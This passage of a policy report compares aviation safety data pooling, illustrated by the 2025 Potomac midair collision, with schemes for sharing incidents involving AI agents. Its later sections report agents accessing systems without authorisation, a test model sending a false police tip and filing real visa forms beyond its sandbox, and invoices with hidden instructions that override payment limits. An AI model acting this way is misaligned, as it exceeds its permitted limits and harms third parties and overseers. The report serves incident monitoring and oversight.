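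The 2013 programme plan called for software that would automatically detect unusual trends by 2014. By 2016 the software would also find abnormal flights that existing risk models had missed, and small groups of flights with unusually high event rates. By 2018 it would estimate the overall likelihood of each dangerous condition. In 2021 the auditors reported that the FAA didn't expect to have predictive capabilities fully in place until 2025.

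It is unclear whether the FAA met that date. The agency moved to a cloud platform to make predictive analysis possible. ASIAS describes using machine learning to reveal patterns and identify safety issues, but it doesn't claim to produce the likelihood estimates planned for 2018. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *DOT Top Management Challenges (FY 2025)* (2024) still lists the FAA's data analysis for preventing close calls on runways as needing improvement.

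Poor data are one cause of the delay. In 2010, GAO warned that national risk analyses might rest on insufficient or untrustworthy information if data collection fell behind changes in air traffic control (Rosenkrans, 2010). Even with perfect recordings, rare problems would be hard to find. Suppose that 100 flights out of 10 million have a hidden problem. Software that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 normal flights would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts would have to examine more than 100 flagged flights, on average, to find each real case, without knowing what the problem looks like.

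A developer that wants software to find strange sessions among millions of agent sessions should likewise budget for people to review the false alarms.

### What pooling would add for agents

Suppose that the agent that pays a company's suppliers occasionally sends money to a supplier's old bank account, even though the supplier has told it about the new one. This happens once in 200,000 sessions. The chance that a company sees no cases is:

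chance of none = (1 − 1/200,000)^(number of sessions)

If a type of incident occurs on average once in 200,000 sessions, a company that reviews 100,000 sessions has a 61% chance of seeing no cases. A pool of one million sessions will contain five cases on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.7%.

If ten companies of this size make up the pool, at least one of them will almost certainly see the failure without any sharing. On average, six companies will see no cases, three will see one and one will see two or more. The three with a single case will probably correct the payment and treat it as a fluke. Pooling helps mainly by bringing these isolated cases together. If an analyst needs three cases to suspect a pattern, a single company has a 1.4% chance of seeing enough, and the pool has an 88% chance.

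Pooling data also saves time. If ten companies each run 100,000 sessions a month, the pool collects a million sessions in a month. One company alone would need ten months to collect that many, and by then it may have replaced the model.

These figures rest on three assumptions:

- Each failure is independent of the others.
- The failure rate is the same in every company's sessions.
- Every failure is detected.

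None of these three assumptions is safe to make about agents. The table shows how the chance of missing the failure entirely changes when one assumption fails and the other two hold.

| Situation | One company misses it | The pool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 61% | 0.7% |
| Failures come in batches of five | 90% | 37% |
| The failure needs a harness that runs a tenth of the pool's sessions | 61% if it uses that harness, otherwise 100% | 61% |
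| Checks detect only one failure in five | 90% | 37% |

Failures are likely to come in batches because agents repeat their mistakes. A badly worded invoice template can fool the same agent every time it arrives, so five failures may all come from one supplier on one afternoon. A pool of a million sessions then gives analysts only one chance, on average, to learn about the fault.

Differences between models and harnesses are more serious. In the third row, the failure occurs once in 200,000 sessions on one harness and never on the others, so nine-tenths of the pool's sessions don't help to find it. Airlines have a milder version of this problem with aircraft types, because each type stays in service for decades, while models and harnesses change within months. The data holder should report how many sessions it has for each important combination of model and harness, because the total can make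 the pool look much more informative than it is.

The weakest assumption may be that someone will detect the errors. A payment to the wrong account looks normal in the log unless somebody compares the account number with the supplier's message. A larger pool won't help much if nobody looks for patterns in it, as the missed wrong-runway events before the Lexington crash showed.

Once analysts have several cases, they can add other sources, as the terrain team did. The deploying business's log might show that the agent had read the supplier's message. The accounting software's log might show that the new account number was saved as a draft and never took effect. The fault would then lie in the accounting software, where neither the developer nor the business would have thought to look, much as the terrain warnings led back to the FAA's own altitudes. The data holder could then search for the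 same sequence in other accounting products.

Agent companies can also test remedies in a way that airlines rarely can. A harness maker could turn on a new check in a random half of its sessions, then compare event rates between the two halves after a few weeks. The difference would show whether the check worked, without the doubts that surround the terrain measures. This would suit common events that cause moderate harm. If the failure is dangerous, everyone should get the remedy at once.

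### What a benchmark report would contain

A company that contributes data should get something useful back each quarter. The invented excerpt below is from a report for a firm whose agent pays suppliers, and it compares the firm with 200 others whose agents do similar work.

| Event | The firm | Group rate | Middle half of the group | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to pay over the limit, per 1,000 payment calls checked | 2.0 (12 of 6,000) | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.5 | Probably high |
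| Runs stopped by a person, per 1,000 runs | 6.0 (30 of 5,000) | 5.5 | 4 to 8 | Ordinary |
| False reports of completion, per 1,000 success reports checked | 2.5 (1 of 400) | 4.0 | 2 to 7 | Too few checks to tell |
| Billed sessions with complete logs | 91% | 97% | 95% to 99% | Missing logs may hide events |

The last column matters most to a firm without a statistician. At the group's rate, this firm would expect six attempts to pay over the limit and would see 12 or more by chance only about 2% of the time, so the result is worth a look. But if the full report covers 50 events, one of them will probably look this unusual by chance, so the firm should check whether the high rate persists next quarter before it rebuilds anything. The firm can conclude almost nothing from the single false report of completion, so its first step there is to check more of its agent's work.

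Besides the table, the report should include:

- the exact rule for each event, with its version, so that the firm can rerun it on its own logs
- the kinds of task, model and harness in the comparison group, in categories broad enough to hide who is in it
- the firm's own trend over earlier quarters, with a mark wherever it changed its model, settings or rules
- written descriptions of new hazards found anywhere in the pool, and how to test for them
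- remedies that other contributors have tried, with any evidence that they worked

When ASIAS issued its first benchmarks, it asked airlines for something like the last item, namely any lessons they learned from the figures and from the changes they made as a result.

Southwest's experience suggests that the first few reports will mostly lead to arguments about the data. The data holder should therefore give each firm a list of its sessions that were counted as events, each identified by a code that only the firm can trace. A firm that finds that 4 of its 12 forbidden payments were test runs can then have the figure corrected. If many firms find the same error, the rule for counting events needs fixing.

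Developers would get a different report. Each should receive the written hazards and remedies and the holder's checks on that developer's own data, but no comparison with its rivals, because with only four developers in the pool, a group average would reveal too much about each one.

Even a perfect benchmark shows only how a firm compares with others. If every agent in the group can fall for the same fraudulent invoice, a firm with an average rate is as exposed as the rest. The holder should say in the report which events it considers too frequent across the whole group, so that firms don't assume an ordinary rate is safe.

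## Making sure that known risks are acted on

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, gives the rate of urgent collision alerts received by airliners near the airport as 13.9 per 10,000 flights in the five years to February 2025, compared with 21.7 nationally. By this common benchmark, the airport had looked better than average. But airliners don't receive these alerts close to the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

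Other data did show the danger, and the airport's own controllers had proposed moving the helicopter route years earlier.

### A helicopter route under an approach path

PSA Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. The controller asked its pilots to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, and they agreed. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac on Helicopter Route 4, which ran beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's 200-foot limit would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew farther out over the river.

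The tower relied on visual separation, in which a helicopter crew says it can see the airliner and agrees to stay clear of it. The Black Hawk's crew did this twice that night, in the dark, with several airliners approaching from the south. Homendy, the board's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter crew had no idea a collision was coming. The airliner's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

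The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to regularly review the route and the available data, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The board also blamed the reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations as a contributing factor.

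### How close is a close encounter?

The number of earlier close encounters depends on the definition and on who was counting.

| What counts | Source | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Radar | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Within 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | Radar | Same | 210 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Radar | Same | 85 |
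| Alert telling airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid a helicopter | Airlines' flight data | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
| Airline pilot reports a close call with a helicopter | ASAP | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |

The NTSB announced the largest figure, 15,214, six weeks after the accident. That is about 13 encounters a day, or 1.6% of the airport's commercial operations. But it includes aircraft up to a nautical mile (more than 6,000 feet) apart. In many of these cases a helicopter crew may have been watching the airliner and keeping clear as agreed, which radar can't show. The 85 closest encounters by the third definition, about two a month, are harder to dismiss.

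Analysts at ASIAS counted the 15,214 encounters from radar data, according to the final report. The figure could easily be mistaken for a count of warnings that somebody had received and ignored. Homendy said in March 2025 that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board's January meeting that ASIAS's first estimate conflicted with its later ones and that the board set up a group to sort out the data.

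Pilots' reports were much rarer than the encounters recorded by radar, but they described the problem well. In April 2024 one crew reported to NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below them on their approach to the airport. Nobody in the tower had warned them. The crew suggested timing arrivals so that airliners and helicopters didn't cross the same stretch of river at the same time.

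### Who had the data

No organisation outside the FAA could see all the evidence. The table shows the main sources, including two radar systems that the FAA uses to study traffic. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, had access to most of these sources.

| Data | Who could see them | What they held or missed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS): flight paths from radar | Air Traffic Organization | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes from 2018 to early 2025; the FAA hadn't used the data to count them |
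| Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA): software that flags risky encounters | Air Traffic Organization and ASIAS | 874 flagged encounters near the airport in three years |
| Airlines' flight data | Each airline, and ASIAS | Alerts to climb or descend, but none from close to the ground |
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | Each airline, and ASIAS | 85 close calls with helicopters among 16,116 reports about the airport |
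| Controllers' compulsory reports | Air Traffic Organization and ASIAS | 90 close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes in 11 years |
| NASA's reporting system, ASRS | Anyone | 33 close calls between 1988 and 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None from the Washington area |

PSA Airlines sent its flight data to ASIAS and reviewed the pooled results every month, but new data took three to six months to appear. The airline had no access to the encounters recorded by radar, and its safety staff saw no heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport.

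The Army had even less information. It didn't take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, and it used its Black Hawks' recordings only for maintenance. Defence policy required flight data monitoring, but an Army official testified that nobody had funded it. Over 13 months, 523 helicopter flights passed through the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, and 260 of them rose above the altitude limit at least once. The NTSB thought Army safety staff would probably have noticed this pattern if they had analysed their own flights.

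Other helicopter operators often didn't know that they had caused alerts in airliners' cockpits. When a helicopter lacks the same warning system, only the airliner's crew gets the alert. One operator changed its procedures after learning of its part in such events, which suggests that telling operators can, on its own, help.

### What ASIAS noticed

ASIAS had found part of the problem. Alerts in the airlines' data showed some risk of collision with helicopters near bridges north and south of the airport, but the data were much weaker for the area between the bridges.

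An airliner's warning system announces "Traffic, traffic" when another aircraft is near. If the danger grows, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, but on the way down it stops doing so below 900 feet to limit unnecessary alerts. The first warning still works at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport didn't save it in their flight data, so collecting the same recordings from more airlines would not have supplied the missing warnings.

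ARIA's radar data could have filled this gap. ASIAS had access to the data but didn't actively monitor them. It doesn't evaluate individual events, though participants can ask it to look for a pattern. The search it failed to run was fairly simple, since the analysts could count the encounters once asked. This failure also supports a warning from DOT OIG (2013), the Transportation Department's inspector general, that the FAA might be missing chances to identify risks with ASIAS data even within its confidentiality rules.

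A routine search should have checked for airliners and helicopters that came close to each other near every busy airport, using several distance thresholds, regardless of what the cockpit alerts showed. Even then, the results might not have led anyone to move Route 4.

### Why the warnings led nowhere

Controllers at the airport knew about the danger before the accident. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of controllers then proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 next to the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled that no one higher up explained why it wasn't adopted.

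The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because it used the word "hotspots" for places on the ground, a reason that didn't address the risk.

FAA rules made regional directors responsible for reviewing helicopter charts every year, but the agency couldn't produce records of any such reviews for Washington.

ARIA's software also worked, flagging 874 encounters, but the FAA reviewers who checked them classed none as a near midair collision. The definition in FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* includes incidents in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and a collision is possible. Helicopters on the two river routes came that close to aeroplanes five or six times a month, so some of the 874 may well have qualified. But the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter crew that had agreed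 to keep clear by sight might not have broken any.

Any safety programme will find it difficult to act on a known risk when thousands of encounters have passed without a collision, because that record can look like proof that the safeguard works. Controllers had seen visual separation succeed so often that they had come to depend on it, and they were under pressure to keep traffic moving. A reviewer needs to ask how much separation would have remained if the helicopter crew had looked at the wrong lights. Over the east bank, only about 75 feet would have remained.

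FAA head Bryan Bedford told senators in May 2026 that "the issue was not a lack of data" but a failure to act on it, according to AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026). His account fits the FAA, but PSA, the Army and the other helicopter operators lacked data that might have changed what they did. The board found that outsiders had too little access to data and that the Air Traffic Organization missed the danger despite having plenty.

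### Four recommendations about data

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations. Four of them deal most directly with sharing and monitoring data:

- **A-26-37** asks the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of encounters and their locations.
- **A-26-38** asks the FAA to notify the parties to a near midair collision or cockpit alert while the data still exist and they can still do something useful.
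- **A-26-45** asks the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters in US airspace.
- **A-26-56** asks the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit safety management and data sharing at all air traffic control facilities, and to publish the results.

The replies came out in May 2026. The Air Current reported that the FAA was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, but that the agency was vague about how it would carry out several of the recommendations. The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations addressed to it, or at least with their intent. The exception concerned the structure of its safety organisation, not flight data monitoring. The inspector general planned to start the audit by September 2026.

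The FAA said that it had fully dealt with seven recommendations and would deal with more than half by the end of 2027. Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out that the NTSB had so far accepted only two of the agency's actions as complete. Homendy had complained in February that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but still hadn't developed a simple definition of a close call (FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*). The ALERT Act, a U.S. House bill, includes sections on close encounters and notification, but in May supporters were still asking lawmakers to combine it with a Senate bill.

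The agency acted faster on the immediate danger. Within two months of the accident, it removed the relevant stretch of Route 4 from its charts. In March 2026, it suspended visual separation between helicopters and other aircraft in much of the busiest airspace. It did so after an analysis, which would have been more valuable before the collision, showed how heavily controllers depended on visual separation.

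### What should be public?

A public database could be built without breaking the promise of confidentiality made to airlines when they joined ASIAS. Most of the information in it could come from government radar and from position signals that anyone with a receiver can pick up, so the FAA could publish a map of encounters without releasing any airline recordings or pilots' reports.

It could therefore divide the information by how it was collected. The public would see how often and where aircraft came close to each other, while the airline's flight data and the pilots' explanations stayed confidential. The explanations need more protection than the radar data because pilots can choose not to give them, whereas radar tracks aircraft whether or not they take part in a safety programme.

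The division isn't perfect, because public flight tracks could reveal the airline. Monthly figures by location would reduce this risk, although a determined observer could still recover some details from public signals. Military flights raise a separate secrecy problem.

The public might also misread the numbers. A newspaper that published only the 15,214 encounters within a mile would make the airport look far more dangerous than one that published only the 85 within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The database should show the number of flights and the number of encounters at several distances, so that readers can see how the count depends on the distance chosen.

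Publishing the data would take some power away from the team that governs ASIAS and approves its releases. With a public database, a helicopter company, a local newspaper or a member of Congress could find a cluster of encounters and ask about it without the team's permission. This seems worth the team's loss of control, especially when the FAA designed the route that caused the problem and would have to admit a mistake to fix it.

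Still, making records public doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. NASA's reports were already public, and so was the FAA's database of near midair collisions until 2021. That database held only 30 reports from near the airport in 34 years. After the accident, a map of radar encounters showed a cluster at the accident site, which would have been harder to overlook than a few scattered reports.

For AI agents, the same principle would keep contributors' logs and engineers' explanations confidential but let outsiders publish what agents did to them. A wholesaler that loses its records to a retailer's agent has made no promise to the data pool, so the pool's rules shouldn't stop it from saying what happened.

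### Watching agents from outside

Radar helped the Washington investigators because neither crew controlled it. The Black Hawk wasn't broadcasting its position, but its transponder answered signals from the ground, so controllers could still see it on radar. Without radar, the investigators would have depended much more on what the aircraft had recorded.

Agents have no radar. An outsider usually sees only the part of an agent's work that reaches its own system:

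| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The payment, its time and the account used | The invoice, and whether a manager approved |
| Website or online service | Logins, requests and changes to data | The user's instructions, and whether a person or an agent was acting |
| Person or business harmed | The missing file or wrong payment | Often, whose agent caused it |

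These outside records are valuable even when incomplete. A developer's checks may miss an event because nobody wrote a rule for it, the harness didn't log it, or staff assumed an exercise was confined to a test system, so a complaint from someone outside the company may be the first sign that something went wrong. The company should count a credible complaint as an event and investigate it even if its own monitoring shows no problem.

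The hard part is identifying the other party to an incident. After the Washington accident, a team at MIT examined 366 alerts near the airport and could confidently identify another aircraft in only 123 of them. The NTSB warned that identification may be difficult months or years after an alert. The same problem would arise with AI agents if a company deleted its logs before anyone complained.

The data holder could help by running a notification service. The wholesaler would submit the time, the account or internet address, and a description of the damage, and contributors would search their own logs for a match. A contributor that found one would have to contact the wholesaler, and the holder would learn that there had been a match. The wholesaler couldn't browse anyone else's logs. The holder would also have to verify requests, since a stalker or a competitor might otherwise use the service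 to find out who had visited a website.

The service should also pass on the notices that companies would owe to outsiders harmed by their agents. US aviation rules already impose a similar duty. An airline that identifies a hazard through its safety management system must tell anyone involved who could address it.

Agents could make matching easier by identifying themselves when they use outside systems, as aircraft do with transponders. The identifier could be a code that only the agent's operator can trace to a user. It wouldn't catch criminals, who could remove it, and it might fail without anyone noticing. The Black Hawk's crew had apparently selected the setting that should have broadcast the helicopter's position, but the equipment didn't broadcast it. Operators would need to check from the receiving end that the identifier arrives.

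Companies also need to know how quickly they examine the data they collect. For each serious event, they should record when it happened, when software flagged it, when a person first looked at it, and when the company told anyone affected. If software flags an outside deletion within a minute but an engineer first reads the alert six weeks later, the company has a staffing or priority problem that better detection won't solve. The three- to six-month delay that PSA described may be tolerable for some trends, but it would be far too long for an agent that can repeat a harmful action overnight.

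### From a finding to a decision

A data pool should keep a register of findings and require a response to each one. Here is an invented entry based on the wholesaler's case.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Agents changing an order sometimes delete the supplier's old records |
| Evidence | 14 cases at six businesses, all with the same harness |
| Owner | The harness maker's head of product safety, by name |
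| Initial answer | Within 7 days |
| Decision and remedy | Within 60 days |
| If the owner does nothing | A written reason, with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Check | The data holder compares deletion rates before and after the change |
| If the deadline passes | The holder publishes a description of the danger |

The owner has to be able to change what causes the danger. In this example, the owner is the harness maker, because six businesses having the same trouble with one harness probably can't fix it by training their staff. If the cause is unclear, the board that governs the pool should name a temporary owner to find it. The owner can't be "industry" or "the safety community", because neither is a specific person or organization that the board can contact.

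The Washington case shows why someone other than the person responsible for a risk has to check that the work was done. The FAA's regional directors were responsible for reviewing the charts, but the agency couldn't show investigators any records of those reviews.

The deadline should depend on the danger. Agents that are deleting strangers' files may need a temporary block within hours, while a slight rise in false reports of completion can wait for the next quarterly review. For ordinary findings, the 90 days that recipients had to answer the NTSB would be a reasonable outer limit for a decision. If the remedy takes longer, as the redesign of approach routes in Northern California did, the owner should set dates for each stage and protect people in the meantime.

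A clock should also start when software first flags a possible pattern. Otherwise a company could avoid the duties by never confirming a finding. The FAA's reviewers looked at 874 encounters and called none of them near midair collisions. Someone outside the reviewing team should recheck a random sample of the cases the team dismisses, including those in which nobody broke a rule.

Owners of a finding must be free to reject a suggested remedy, because some remedies cost too much or create a new danger. If a pool treats every suggestion as an order, it will soon get weaker suggestions. The NTSB lets recipients decline its recommendations but, as the FAA explains, they must formally respond and say what they are or aren't doing and why. According to the NTSB, a recommendation stays open until its board votes to close it. For agents, the governing board should likewise decide when to close a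 finding, and representatives of the company that owns the finding shouldn't vote.

When a refusal to act is in writing, other people can check the reasons for it. If the FAA had needed to explain why it was keeping Route 4, someone would have had to defend a gap of 75 feet. The explanation might have been bad, as it was with the hotspots, but the controllers could have taken it to the inspector general or Congress.

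An official response doesn't guarantee action. The NTSB has pressed the FAA since 2008 to require equipment that shows pilots the position signals from nearby aircraft. The FAA replied in official letters that its existing rules were adequate, and years passed without a requirement. A register for agents would have the same weakness unless there were consequences for missing a deadline or giving a poor reason for not acting.

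### When confidentiality should end

Ending confidentiality is the most useful consequence that a data holder with no power to punish can impose. The data holder should do this in stages, because different people need different information.

People whom an agent has harmed, or is about to harm, should be told immediately. The wholesaler needs to know which records the agent deleted and whether the agent still has access, but it doesn't need the retailer's other logs. Other businesses using the same harness need a warning and a safe setting, but not the wholesaler's name.

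If the owner misses the deadline without a good reason, the holder should tell the public about the danger. It should leave out contributors' names where possible, and always leave out instructions that would help an attacker. Readers may still guess which developer is involved because there are so few, but withholding the warning for that reason would let every large developer keep a known danger secret.

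If the danger continues and could cause serious harm, the holder should give the owner's name and the relevant finding to a regulator. The regulator could then use its own powers to get the original records. The FAA's confidentiality rules have a similar exception for continuing dangers.

Companies will object that they can't speak freely if a private finding may become public. Some will probably report less, so the holder should expect to lose a few early warnings. The rule limits this damage by keeping honest mistakes confidential, even embarrassing ones, as long as the owner is dealing with them. A developer can share 100 near misses without being publicly named if it fixes the causes on time.

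The governing board should decide disputes within a fixed time, perhaps ten days, with the owner allowed to argue its case but not to vote. If the board can't reach a decision, the holder should publish the general warning. If every disclosure required agreement, the owner could delay it by continuing to disagree.

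## How current AI sharing schemes compare with the airline arrangement

The main AI sharing schemes cover incidents, attacks or research findings. None would pool records of ordinary operations as ASIAS does. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) borrows most openly from aviation, but it is modeled on NASA's reporting system, not ASIAS.

### What SAFE would require

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, opened it for comment on 4 August (Linux Foundation, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*, 2026).

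According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report an AI system that:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so

Companies would also report certain near misses. A company couldn't avoid reporting by explaining that its agent mistook a real system for a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". This rule is sensible because a log can't reliably show what an agent believed.

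The draft sets a series of deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit. It also reports that security, legal and investigative constraints can override the 30-day deadline, so a company with cautious lawyers might publish very little.

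After an incident, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. This would improve on existing AI incident databases, which rely on volunteers and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, as Ezell and colleagues point out. Investigators therefore often can't use them to find causes. But any such list also shapes what people will later recognise as an incident, according to *what the evidence list actually defines*, an article by the AI company TinyFish. For example, if a harness doesn't record which password an agent used, nobody can show that it used the wrong one.

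Government agencies could join SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". In ASIAS, by contrast, the FAA funds the program and provides one of the governing team's two chairs. Companies may speak more freely when the government only observes, but SAFE can't promise them protection from punishment because only governments can. The draft has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details.

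In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance has kept growing. GitLab, which makes software development tools, joined on 19 October, but its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) explains the decision without mentioning SAFE.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still outside the alliance in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). At a conference in Prague that month, someone asked Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, whether members would share information with their rivals. He replied that success would depend on the participants, and that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. As airlines found with ASIAS, a program can have many members and still have large gaps in coverage. The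 gap here is especially serious because the incidents that prompted SAFE involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Why SAFE would not produce rates

The Linux Foundation gives NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as its example of confidential learning. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE was modelled on ASRS, and compared the harness to a flight recorder. Aviation has separate arrangements for confidential reports and flight recorders. SAFE would attach a recording to each confidential report, which should make its reports more informative than many of NASA's.

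It leaves out routine monitoring, and a pilot's story shows why that matters. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, recalls flying through a corner of restricted airspace in California because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction. He thought he had permission to enter, but the controller had told him to stay out. He reported it to NASA. His report explained the violation, but it couldn't show how many other pilots made the same mistake that month.

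SAFE would have the same limitation. If reports of unauthorised access doubled from one quarter to the next, the data wouldn't show whether agents had become more dangerous or whether members had run more agents or checked more logs.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and they took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. But the institute's researchers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading the figure as a failure rate for commercial products. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require logs of that use.

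Routine checks would also find incidents sooner. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If SAFE's deadline of four business days ran from discovery, it would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model couldn't load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

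The technology for more regular monitoring largely exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial products. Available technology isn't enough for a data pool, however, because these methods work only if the business running the model cooperates, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a model's training does.

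### The Frontier Model Forum and MITRE

The largest developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first stage. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

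- weaknesses in models, such as a form of words that defeats their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to act on its own

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving defences. A developer that learned of a rival's weakness could test its own agent for the same weakness, but couldn't use the information in a sales presentation. ASIAS members accept a similar restriction.

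In the supplier-payment example, an invoice whose hidden instructions made the agent ignore its payment limit would fit the first category. An agent that split a large payment in two unprompted might not fit any of them. The forum kept the scope narrow so that the specialists who receive the information can act on it. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures or examples that an outsider could check.

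MITRE, which holds the ASIAS data, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. Organisations report attacks on AI systems and other failures, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with a trusted group. The initiative is linked to ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. MITRE has the experience to run something like ASIAS for agents, but its AI initiative collects incident reports, not routine logs.

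The table compares the three schemes with ASIAS.

| Feature | ASIAS | SAFE, as drafted | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE's AI initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine data or incidents | Both | Incidents and certain near misses | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents |
| Defined rates | Events per flight | None | None | None |
| De-identification | Before analysts combine records | In published findings | No general method described | Before reports reach other members |
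| Legal protection | Good against the FAA and public requests; poor in court | None of its own | Agreement between members | No special statute |
| Neutral holder | MITRE | Promised, with no single vendor in control | No; the developers fund the forum | MITRE |
| Feedback to contributors | Benchmarks, studies and closed meetings | Recommended controls, tests and detection rules | Other members' findings | Anonymised incident reports |
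| Public findings | Some, after approval | Some reports and guidance, where appropriate | General briefs | Some case studies |

The row on rates matters most. A company could learn of a danger through any of the three AI schemes, but none could show whether its own agents ran into that danger unusually often or whether a remedy had made it rarer.

The two schemes also have different members. Four of the six developers in the forum's first stage are outside the alliance behind SAFE, while many businesses that build products with AI are in the alliance but not the forum. An agent's record is often divided between the developer and one of these businesses, so neither scheme could easily assemble the whole record.

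Some agents would escape both schemes, because when somebody runs an agent on their own machine, the developer may have no log to share. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that also covers models anyone can download. It cites a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration in which such models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. SAFE at least intends to cover open models and invites the businesses that deploy them, so it could reach agents that the forum doesn't.

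### Washington's new reporting channel

The US government began building its own reporting system in October 2026. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to share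 information about both with NIST and the NSA, and to tell the public what they can as early as feasible.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* doesn't count actions directed by an attacker as control incidents. An agent that pays a false invoice because of instructions hidden in it has been attacked, while the same payment made without such instructions may be a control incident. The distinction is useful to investigators because the remedies differ, but it would be a poor basis for counting, since a company may need weeks to find the hidden text and would then have to reclassify the event. A data pool should count the forbidden payment first and record the cause later.

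The new system also creates a risk the forum warned about in May, that companies will share less if a voluntary conversation can trigger a duty to report. The government now wants both immediate disclosure of incidents and candid accounts of near misses. It will probably get fewer candid accounts unless it keeps the two kinds of reporting separate.

Less publicized work at NIST could matter more for rates. The agency plans to examine how companies should log AI systems' activity and may update its guidance on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

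### Where supporters and critics disagree

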